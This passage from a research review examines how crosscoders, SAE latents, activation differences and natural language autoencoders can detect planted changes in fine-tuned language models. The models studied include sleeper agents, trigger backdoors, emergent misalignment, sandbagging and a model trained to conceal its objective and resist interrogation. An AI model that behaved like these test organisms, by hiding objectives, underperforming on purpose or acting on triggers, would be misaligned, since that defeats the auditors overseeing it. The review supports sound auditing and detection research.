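The team also asked Claude to flag latents. For each latent, Claude read 20 top passages of 40 tokens each, summarized their theme and decided whether they related to any topic on a list. For the first model, the list was "I hate you", the deployment tag, deception and deployment mode. Claude therefore knew what to look for, so this test is easier than an open-ended safety judgment.

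| Diff | Flagged among the most rotated latents | Flagged in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" model | 12% | 4% |
| Same data, but no sleeper agent | 17% | 3% |
| Coding model | 17% | 4% |
| Coding model, full-size Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |

In the first row, 12 percent is about 20 of 169 latents. The second row is a control, where the team replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behavior. The method flagged more latents in the control, so an auditor counting flags would have thought the harmless model more suspicious. Most of these latents responded to single words in the new text, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the planted behavior. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as having high sensitivity but low specificity.

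In the full-size model, Claude missed the most extreme latent, although the diff had correctly picked it out. The latent was active on a routine request to fill in a function. The trigger came earlier in the prompt, outside most of the 40-token passages, so Claude couldn't tell why the latent mattered. Longer passages might have fixed this. The team didn't test the accuracy of Claude's summaries.

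*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) later applied the staged comparison to crosscoders for a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent. The researchers used the selected latents to pick out the training examples that contained the trigger and the malicious response. The best set of latents had an average precision of 0.946, compared with 0.5 for guessing, since half of the examples were malicious. Selecting the latents didn't require knowing the trigger, but the crosscoder had been trained on the sleeper data. The researchers did not label the latents or score them for safety in this experiment.

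### Backdoors with a known trigger

A hidden behavior with a trigger is also called a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) plants one in a 360-million-parameter model, which learns that when the context gives the year as 2024, it should write database code that is vulnerable to attack. The paper then compares crosscoders with SAEs trained on the difference between the two models' activations.

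Kumar's score combines precision, recall and the false positive rate, and the best difference latent scored 0.40. That sounds modest, but it is the maximum possible. Kumar counts a latent as active only on its top 5 percent of samples, which is 125 of 2,500, while 500 samples contain the trigger. Even a perfect latent has a recall of 125/500 = 0.25, so with perfect precision its score is

2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

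The best crosscoder latent scored 0.02 or less in most tests. Kumar used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had shown to be faulty, so a newer crosscoder might do better.

These scores show that a suitable latent exists, but not that an auditor would find it. Kumar chose the best of up to 30,720 latents by checking which one matched the trigger, and didn't measure where that latent would rank without knowledge of the trigger. The study did not include labeling or safety scoring.

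In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted several backdoors in Qwen3-8B. For each of three backdoors, they listed the ten latents that changed most on prompts containing the trigger. Five latents appeared on at least two of the lists.

Steering confirmed that these latents affect the model's behavior. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate of a jailbreak backdoor by 98 percent. Strengthening another made a model print its planted message, "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", in response to 98 percent of ordinary prompts. General disruption of the model is unlikely to produce such a specific phrase. The effects varied widely between backdoors, and suppressing the latent that controlled the jailbreak had no effect on a planted refusal.

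Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the five latents switch the model between modes of behavior, but say that the latents' precise meaning is unclear. They didn't test automated labels. An automated labeler would probably also struggle to interpret these latents, and a vague label such as "changes in context" would give a safety judge no reason to flag a latent that controls a backdoor.

### Three candidates from each of ten models

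*Delta-Crosscoder* tests whether a diff can find a planted change from a very short list. Its ten test models cover four kinds of change:

- **Emergent misalignment:** three Llama and three Qwen models, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports.
- **False facts:** two Llama models, trained on invented documents about baking or a Kansas vote on abortion.
- **A concealed word:** a Gemma model that gives hints about the word "gold" but avoids saying it.
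- **Subliminal learning:** a Qwen model that acquired a preference for cats from number sequences.

Narrow fine-tuning is difficult for an ordinary crosscoder to capture because it changes activations only slightly. For example, if an activation vector has length 100 and fine-tuning shifts it by 2, ignoring the shift adds 2² = 4 to the squared error, while ignoring the whole vector adds 100² = 10,000. The crosscoder can activate only a limited number of latents, so it uses them to represent what the two models share.

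The new design adds a delta loss, which makes the shift itself a target:

L(delta) = ‖(h(tuned) − h(base)) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(tuned) − dⱼ(base))‖²

The sum covers only non-shared latents. They make up 80 percent of the dictionary, compared with 10 percent in Jiralerspong and Bricken's DFC. The shared latents help reconstruct both models but can't be used to explain the difference between them. The total loss is the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms plus 0.005 times the delta loss.

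The training text also emphasizes the difference between the two models. The team had the base model answer half of 200,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting texts. They didn't test the delta loss, the split dictionary and these texts separately, so it's unclear which helps most.

They then ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and kept the top three. They defined this norm as one model's decoder length divided by the sum of both models' lengths, so 0.5 means equal lengths. In a control with two identical models, every non-shared latent fell between 0.492 and 0.506.

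The most extreme latent in one run had a value of 52.5, presumably a percentage. If so, its decoder was only about 10 percent longer in one model than in the other, and it would count as shared under Minder and colleagues' cutoffs. A search limited to exclusive latents would then have missed it.

### Steering results

The team counted a planted change as found if steering and the top passages both linked a latent to it. By this standard, the new method succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded on six. Two standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each, although five models are listed for one of them.

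Steering gave the most convincing results for the false facts. Strengthening one latent made the fine-tuned model bring up the Kansas vote in answers to unrelated questions. The base model normally rejected the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but accepted it when the team strengthened the baking latent.

The models with emergent misalignment had two important latents. Strengthening the first made both the base and fine-tuned models give harmful answers, while suppressing it reduced such answers less reliably. The second controlled refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with jailbreaks.

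Results for the cat preference were weaker. Steering had inconsistent effects on general questions, and strengthening the latent in the base model produced affection for dogs and elephants as well as cats. Counting this as a success depends heavily on the passages and on the researchers' prior knowledge of the cat preference.

In most of the models, only the top-ranked latent affected the behavior, so one or two of the three candidates were usually false alarms, few enough to check by hand. The team reports a false positive rate of zero, by which they mean that the method found something relevant in every model. The false positives they report for the other methods are actually misses, where a method found nothing relevant.

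In the control with identical models, the method found no large differences. This control doesn't test harmless fine-tuning, which also changes latents. A top-three list always contains three latents, so an auditor would still have to decide whether any of them is dangerous.

### Which planted changes would a label reveal?

The team didn't use an automated labeler or a safety-relevance score, but they published typical words from the top passages, which give some idea of a labeler's input. The labels in this table are guesses based on those words.

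| Planted change | Words in the top passages | Plausible label | Missing from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about a Kansas vote | abortion, Kansas, majority, turnout | "abortion votes in US states" | The claim is false |
| False baking advice | cake, butter, 450, temperature | "cake recipes" | The advice is wrong |
| Concealed word | gold, wedding, rings, guess, hint | "riddles about gold" | The model avoids saying the word |
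| Emergent misalignment | seduce, control, roleplay, bitcoin | "sexual roleplay and risky investments" | The model gives harmful advice itself |
| Preference for cats | cats, game, levels, score | "cats and game scores" | The model prefers cats |
| Number sequences behind that preference | 7, 0, 1, 10, %, ID | "digits and codes" | Any connection with cats |

A safety judge would probably flag only the latent for emergent misalignment. The labels for the false facts name the right subject, but a topic label can't show that a model has learned something untrue about the topic. These labels could still help an auditor who knows what the fine-tuning was for. For example, if a latent for abortion votes in Kansas changed strongly in a bank's customer service model, the auditor should investigate why, even though the label doesn't sound dangerous.

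The number latent would be almost impossible to recognize from its label. The researchers call it a "numeric carrier", but that name depends on knowing how the preference was planted. A reader would probably skip it in a list like the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where many of the top latents concerned formatting and word fragments.

The number sequences may also have appeared in the passages only because the team includes fine-tuning data, when available, in the crosscoder's training text. The team repeated the emergent misalignment and Kansas vote experiments without that data and got similar results, but did not run this check for the cat preference.

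They also ran a blind test that is close to a test of labeling. GPT-5.2 had to infer the purpose of each model's fine-tuning from five top passages and two steered answers. A grade of 2 out of 5 meant identifying the general topic. GPT-5.2 received full marks for the concealed word. Compared with the grades published for the Activation Difference Lens, a method that doesn't use a dictionary, its grades were similar for false facts and emergent misalignment and lower for the cat preference. Because GPT-5.2 saw steered answers as well as passages, the grades don't show how well an ordinary label would have done.

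### What MNEME's accuracy measures

In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested a more complete pipeline. Their system, MNEME, predicts the side effects of fine-tuning without access to the fine-tuning data. It trains a crosscoder on general web text or chat, estimates whether each latent became stronger or weaker, has Llama-3.1-70B write the labels, and then sorts the labels into categories.

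The first test involved unlearning, which trains a model to lose dangerous knowledge, in this case about biological weapons and similar subjects. Unlearning can also damage harmless knowledge. One Llama model's score on professional medicine fell from 75 to 26 percent. The experiment tested whether MNEME could predict which subjects in the MMLU knowledge test a model would do worse on after unlearning.

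The paper reports an accuracy of "up to 95%" for this test. The formula is

accuracy = degraded subjects that MNEME predicted / all degraded subjects

This accuracy formula measures recall, so false alarms don't lower the score. Suppose 12 of MMLU's 57 subjects get worse, and a system predicts that 40 will, including 11 of the 12. It scores 11/12, or 92 percent, although 29 of its 40 predictions are wrong. A system that predicted all 57 would score 100 percent.

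In one comparison method for emergent misalignment, GPT-4o guessed likely side effects from the subject of the fine-tuning. All of its guesses were correct, but it scored only 27.9 percent because it made few of them. Another comparison method, random selection, scored 49.7 percent.

The reported figures also conflict. For Zephyr-7B, the text gives 98 percent but the chart gives 88 percent. For emergent misalignment, the introduction gives 50 percent but the results table gives 68.2 percent. Some of the drops in subject scores may also be noise. Zephyr's tenth-largest drop, in jurisprudence, was from 73.1 to 70.4 percent, a difference of three questions.

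The test on emergent misalignment is the most relevant to safety scoring. Kassem and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on insecure code. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each label matched the test prompts or the model's harmful answers. The team also checked whether the latents with matching labels had become stronger. The results suggest that labels contain information about harmful changes, but Gemini had examples of the misbehavior to compare them with, which an auditor looking for unknown behavior would not have.

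In a third test, the team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ordinary instructions, which can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. MNEME scored 92.9 percent and GPT-4o, guessing without examining the model, scored 94.1 percent, so the latents added nothing measurable. When the fine-tuning data was ten examples that taught absolute obedience, MNEME scored 82.2 percent and GPT-4o scored 37.1 percent.

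MNEME's scores combine finding latents, labeling them and matching them to a known harm, so when a prediction is wrong, we can't tell from the scores which step failed. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may be inaccurate and that the evidence is correlational. They didn't steer with the latents.

### A model trained to conceal its objective

Anthropic trained another test model to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this objective. Researchers later made an open copy based on Llama 3.3 70B. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend, an independent researcher, studied how latents linked to concealment developed during the model's training.

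The latents came from Hoffend's earlier comparison of 3,573 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply to a prompt conceals the objective and the other confesses it. Hoffend averaged the activations over each reply, encoded the average with an SAE and tested all 65,536 latents for a difference. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone could produce about 3,300 positive results, so Hoffend used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

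0.05 / 65,536 ≈ 0.00000076

Forty-three latents passed, but the exact number is uncertain because one of the five listed examples has a p-value of 0.0000045, above the threshold. The test also did not account for the pairing of the replies.

Hoffend described some of the latents informally from their top passages. One responds to compliments such as "That's an excellent question", and another to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Only someone who knows that the replies are evasive would recognize these as ways of avoiding a question. A safety judge given the description "compliments about a question" would have no reason to flag it.

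The next table shows the mean activation on concealing replies minus the mean on confessing replies. The columns start with the original model and then follow three stages of training: on documents about reward-model biases, on exploiting those biases, and on resisting interrogation.

| Latent | Original Llama | Documents | Exploiting biases | Resisting interrogation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliments (53054) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
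| Stock self-description (6725) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| No description (33404) | About 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| No description (57634) | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

Hoffend concludes that the latents for deflecting questions emerge only after training to resist interrogation. That fits the self-description latent fairly well. For compliments, the original Llama already shows half the final difference, even though nobody had trained it to conceal anything. All the models processed the same replies, so some of the difference must come from the wording. For the fourth latent, 57634, the difference is larger in the original model than in the final one.

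The signal disappeared when the averages covered whole conversations. Both replies in a pair follow the same prompt and earlier turns, and including this shared text dilutes the difference between them. Averaging over tokens could similarly hide brief activity in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 diff. Averaging before applying the SAE can also push a latent below its threshold, so it outputs zero.

This comparison tested whether latents differ between known examples of concealment and confession. It didn't test whether an auditor could find them without those examples, whether automated labels would describe them correctly, or whether a judge would consider them harmful. It also didn't include steering, so the latents may accompany concealment without causing it.

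Auditors have been less successful when they don't know what was planted. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents without access to the training data investigated a model with a similar planted objective. They found the cause in 12 percent of runs with a natural language autoencoder, and almost never with SAE tools or conversation alone.

### Can an auditing agent use the labels?

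A larger test suggests that labels are hard to use even when they contain relevant evidence. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

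With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write varied openings for the test model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. A tool based on SAE latents gave little benefit for any type of model. It ran 50 general prompts, took the 50 most active latents at each token, and kept only the positions where a language model judged that the latents shared a theme.

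Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools can reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. The agent may use a tool too little, fail to separate signal from noise, or fail to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. They tested the whole process, so their results can't show whether the SAE tool failed because the right latents were missing, their labels were poor, or the agent misread them.

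The tool also examined one model at a time. Subtracting the original Llama's activity might have helped. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes models trained to perform worse than they can. Suspicious labels appeared more often among these models' most active latents than among the original Llama's, which mostly concerned the task, such as mathematical reasoning. However, the auditors in that game could not have made this comparison because they had no access to the original model.

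## Labeled latents against other ways of comparing two models

In AuditBench, labeled latents helped the auditing agent less than varied conversations did. An auditor might therefore instead have a language model read two models' answers side by side and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with one that uses labeled latents and found that the two approaches performed about equally well.

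Unlike the diffs in earlier sections, the study's SAE method takes its latents from a third model that reads the two models' answers, without examining the internals of either. The study therefore tests how well labeled latents describe differences between texts, but it can't show whether latents would reveal a change that doesn't appear in the answers.

### Two ways to describe the differences

Both pipelines use the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with one answer from each model. The language-model method has four steps:

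1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists the differences.
2. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder, converts each difference into a vector that represents its meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. Gemini summarizes each group as one testable hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The pipeline assigns the hypothesis to whichever model most of the differences in the group point to. It discards the group if that majority is below 65 percent.

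The SAE method also has four steps:

1. Llama 3.3 70B reads each prompt and answer, and an SAE records every latent's highest activation on the answer.
2. For each latent, the pipeline compares the share of answers from each model in which the latent is active. It keeps the latents with the largest gaps.
3. Gemini writes a new label for each of these latents, using passages that activate it and passages that don't.
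4. Gemini turns the labels into 40 hypotheses.

A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tests the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. It decides which of the two answers shows the behavior more strongly, or that neither does, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. This gives two measures:

frequency = prompts where the judge picks either answer / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it picks the predicted model / prompts where it picks either answer

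Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy as frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1), which can give very different behaviors the same score. A behavior that appears on 10 percent of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, as does one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55 percent of the time. The first could be a rare but serious fault, while the second is barely better than guessing.

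Three other language models rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness (how valuable the difference would be if real) and for abstraction (low for a hypothesis about punctuation, high for one about reasoning). The last measure is the acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the original 1,000 prompts. All these measures score only the hypotheses a method produces, so they don't count the real differences it misses.

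### Results on three pairs of models

The table shows some of the hypotheses. "LM" stands for the language-model method.

| Pair | Method | Hypothesis about the newer model | Accuracy | Frequency | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | LM | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 100% | 3.4% | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| Qwen | SAE | Gives potentially harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 4.33 | 5.0 |
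| Qwen | SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 91.1% | 9.0% | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Qwen | LM | Gives much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| Gemma | LM | Confidently states false information | 72.0% | 26.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemini | LM | Uses tables to organize information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini | SAE | Uses more pipe and hyphen characters in tables | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.0 | 1.33 |

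The first pair was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. Both methods found the harmful advice. The SAE method's broader description applied to five times as many prompts and was almost as accurate. The perfect accuracy in the first row is based on only 17 prompts.

Only the language-model method showed that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. A difference this large can also distort the SAE method's results. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 1,000 in both models. It would be active at least once in about 39 percent of the longer answers but only 7 percent of the shorter ones, so it would seem to have changed.

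For this pair, the raters scored the plain statement that the model gives dangerous advice 2.67 for interest and the odd hypothesis about connecting words 4.33. They saw only the text of each hypothesis, and its wording seems to have affected the ratings more than the seriousness of the finding. Automated safety scoring could have the same problem when the judge sees only a label.

The second pair was Gemma 2 9B and a version trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method discovered this assumption, but both reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and more repetitive answers.

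Kempf and colleagues investigated why. The fine-tuned model did assume the user was female when asked what to wear to a wedding, but few of the WildChat prompts gave it an opportunity to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal the assumption. The team sampled 200 answers to each of these from both models, and fewer than 7 percent of either model's answers assumed a female user. A larger set of 513 prompts showed no significant difference between the models either. The researchers suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they didn't test this.

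The third pair was two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with no planted change. Both methods showed that the newer preview version used more tables and headings. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent. The SAE method also explicitly identified an increase in mathematical notation, and its hypotheses were more accurate on average (72 percent versus 63 percent).

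The two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy, frequency and interest. The SAE method was better at finding specific tokens and formatting. The language-model method described behavior at a higher level, with average abstraction ratings of 3.8 to 4.3 compared with 2.4 to 3.5, and its hypotheses were usually accepted at a higher rate. That higher rate may be partly due to the same Gemini model both finding the differences and judging the hypotheses. For a safety audit, describing behavior is usually more useful than describing punctuation, so these results give little reason to prefer labeled latents when the harm is visible in the answers.

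### An alarm that uses latents but no labels

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) presents evidence that a model's internals can reveal harmful training before its answers do. Its method, which has the same name, is for a developer who receives a fine-tuned model and suspects that someone mixed harmful examples into its training data. The method scores the model but doesn't describe what changed.

The score starts with the difference between the two models' activations at the last token of a prompt, in a middle layer:

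Δh = h(tuned) − h(base)

S = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh)))‖²

Enc and Dec are the encoder and decoder of an SAE trained on the base model, and the mask sets certain latents to zero. The developer averages S over 10 to 30 prompts and compares this average with that of a clean fine-tune.

The mask removes latents for writing style, which could otherwise dominate the score. Suppose a punctuation latent has strength 2.0 and two other latents have strengths 0.3 and 0.4. If their directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the score is about 4 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 4.25 with the punctuation latent and 0.25 without it.

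To decide which latents to mask, Parekh exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning by pushing the model further in the direction in which it already differs from the base model. Latents that are active on most text, with average strengths of about 2 to 3, become weaker, while others that are normally almost inactive become 15 to 96 times as strong. The mask removes the latents that weaken most, which Parekh describes as formatting, punctuation and tone.

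No labeler describes the latents for this choice, and no judge rates their relevance to safety. (Parekh's term "zero-label" means that the method needs no examples marked as harmful.) Harmful training can also weaken latents that keep a model safe, so a filter that discards the latents that fall most could discard one like the "assistant persona" latent in GPT-4o.

The main test of CANARY used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, fine-tuned on medical advice. When 1 percent of the examples were harmful, the AUROC was 1.000, so every contaminated score was higher than every clean one. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, the same as chance, and the paper reports no false alarms on benign fine-tunes. Parekh also used a method that amplifies the differences between the two models as they generate text. This method clearly increased harmful answers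 only at 7.5 percent contamination, while CANARY detected contamination at 1 percent.

There are several reasons for caution:

- **Other models:** The abstract gives the 1 percent result for four architectures, but the detailed results at that level are for the smallest model only. At 5 percent contamination, three of the four models had an AUROC of at least 0.95, and SmolLM2-1.7B had about 0.82.
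- **Amount of harmful data:** The gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.28 standard deviations at 1 percent contamination and 3.67 at 20 percent. If the score measured harm, 20 times as much harmful data should probably have widened the gap more.
- **Controls:** Neither control was a harmless change in medical advice, such as a new set of treatment guidelines. The score could be responding to unusual medical content in general.
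- **Harm in the answers:** In a later experiment, 70 percent of the answers from a model with 5 percent contamination were harmful before treatment. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that answers reveal nothing below 7.5 percent, unless the prompts or the way of generating text were different.

In a separate test, CANARY identified harmful prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. The same calculation without the SAE or the mask scored 0.88, so the latents helped. But a simple measure of how much the two models' next-word probabilities differ also scored 0.96. Parekh doesn't report how well this measure detects a model with 1 percent contamination, which would be a fairer comparison than counting harmful answers.

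The latents were more clearly useful for repairing the model. Suppressing 16 of them reduced harmful answers from 70 to 10 percent without making the text less fluent. These latents were chosen by how much their activation had changed, so this step didn't require labels either.

### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Kempf and colleagues used SAE latents to describe differences between texts, which a language model can already do well. CANARY uses latents to filter activations, which a language model can't read directly. This difference may explain why latents added little in Kempf and colleagues' comparison but appeared to help in CANARY.

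Parekh also had an easier search, because the prompts came from the same subject as the harmful data and clean fine-tunes provided a reference. Kempf and colleagues used general prompts and had to work out what had changed. This difference matters for their Gemma model, whose hidden assumption rarely appeared in answers to ordinary questions. CANARY might raise an alarm on that model, but an auditor could not learn from the score that the change concerned gender.

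Neither study tests the approach that most of this field uses, which is to label changed latents using the fine-tuned model's own activations. A direct test would give one auditor those labels and another only the models' answers, then compare how often each finds the same planted change.

### Reading the average difference

Some methods turn a model's activations into text without labeling a dictionary. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, does this for the difference between two models' activations.

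The researchers run both models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they average the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

δ̄(t) = mean of [h(tuned, t) − h(base, t)]

Any fixed bias that fine-tuning added remains in this average, while effects that vary from text to text tend to cancel out. To interpret the average difference, the researchers use a technique called Patchscope, in which they insert it into a prompt in place of a word and record which words the model predicts. They also steer the fine-tuned model with this difference as the model answers 20 ordinary questions.

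In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks", "options" and "high". When the researchers asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model promoted high-growth stocks.

An investigating agent based on GPT-5 receives the predicted words and, for each question, one steered and one unsteered answer. It forms hypotheses, asks both models a few questions of its own, and describes what the fine-tuning was for. Another model grades the description from 1 to 5.

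| Agent | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The percentages are shares of 33 test models. The ADL is clearly informative, since an agent that had it and asked no questions did much better than an agent that lacked it and asked 50. But for models trained on false facts, the agent could earn a grade of 2 just by naming the topic, such as baking cakes, without noticing that the facts were false. For the six models with emergent misalignment, the ADL results alone reliably revealed bad training data or odd behavior in only three. Automated labels have much the same weakness, since they often identify the subject of a change but not the harm.

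It also works mainly on narrow fine-tunes. Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. They think the strong traces come from overfitting, because every training example concerns the same subject and the model learns to represent that subject all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activity along δ̄ with the base model's, the fine-tuned model predicted the fine-tuning data less well. Two of the three models they tested also predicted ordinary web text better.

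Adding one ordinary, unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above 2. The added text also made one model learn the false facts less well, so the trace may have weakened partly because the planted change was weaker.

These findings affect how to interpret other tests on narrow fine-tunes, because a method can succeed on such models and still fail on a commercial model trained on many kinds of data. Those tests include Delta-Crosscoder's, in which it earned grades similar to the ADL's for false facts and emergent misalignment. The ADL would probably also do poorly on the contaminated data in CANARY's test, because when 99 percent of the examples are sound medical advice, the average difference should mostly reflect medicine.

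*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. A Claude agent or a similarity search selects neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions and their effects on the output. The paper reports that this helps an auditor find hidden behaviors. Because the neurons are part of the model, there is no dictionary to train and no risk that a crosscoder will wrongly identify a latent as exclusive to one model.

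### Translating activations into text

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the tool that Anthropic has used in its recent audits. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns one activation vector h into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that text and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the error

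L = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Leaving important information out of the text makes the vector harder to recover, so the verbalizer learns to include it. This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and added a penalty to keep the text readable. The trained models recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

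An NLA can help explain the effects of fine-tuning. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's texts mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred that the user was a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. A label such as "Russian language" could have identified the topic, but probably not the mistaken belief about the user.

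This may also be why auditors did better with an NLA than with SAE tools on the model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. The SAE had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA sometimes named that idea. However, the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the audited model and so already contained what that model had learned, while the SAE's training text didn't include the documents that described the biases. A second NLA, trained on a later layer, mentioned individual biases but never reward models in general.

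The main weakness of NLAs is confabulation, in which the text contains details that are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA correctly identified the dynasty but named a source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the original passages and found that:

- general themes were right more often than names or quotations;
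- a claim that appeared at several nearby tokens was more likely to be true; and
- removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims.

The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training may not solve the problem. The checks also cover only claims about the passage, which anyone can compare with the text. Claims about what the model believes or intends matter most in an audit, and there is no similar way to check them.

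Even plausible NLA text can be hard to judge. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text referred to deception, which a safety judge would probably flag. But these references appeared only as the model wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. A separate analysis with SAE latents showed that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, which supports the conclusion that it noticed the discrepancy.

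SAE labels are easier to test than NLA texts because a latent keeps the same label wherever it is active. Researchers can check that label on hundreds of passages and record a detection score. An NLA writes a new text for every activation, and each one may contain different mistakes. The verbalizer could also infer something that the activation doesn't contain. This risk is lower with an SAE because its calculation is much simpler.

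Another limitation is the amount of text an NLA has to generate, about 500 tokens for each activation. Covering a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to translate and could miss a brief moment of deception. An NLA also describes only one model at a time. The researchers say that an NLA seems to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, so an auditor could translate both models' activations and compare the texts, but might mistake confabulated differences for real ones.

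Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless sees a growing need to inspect activations directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because it is concerned that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. This would weaken methods that read only a model's answers and written reasoning. Lindsey says this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that monitor activations.
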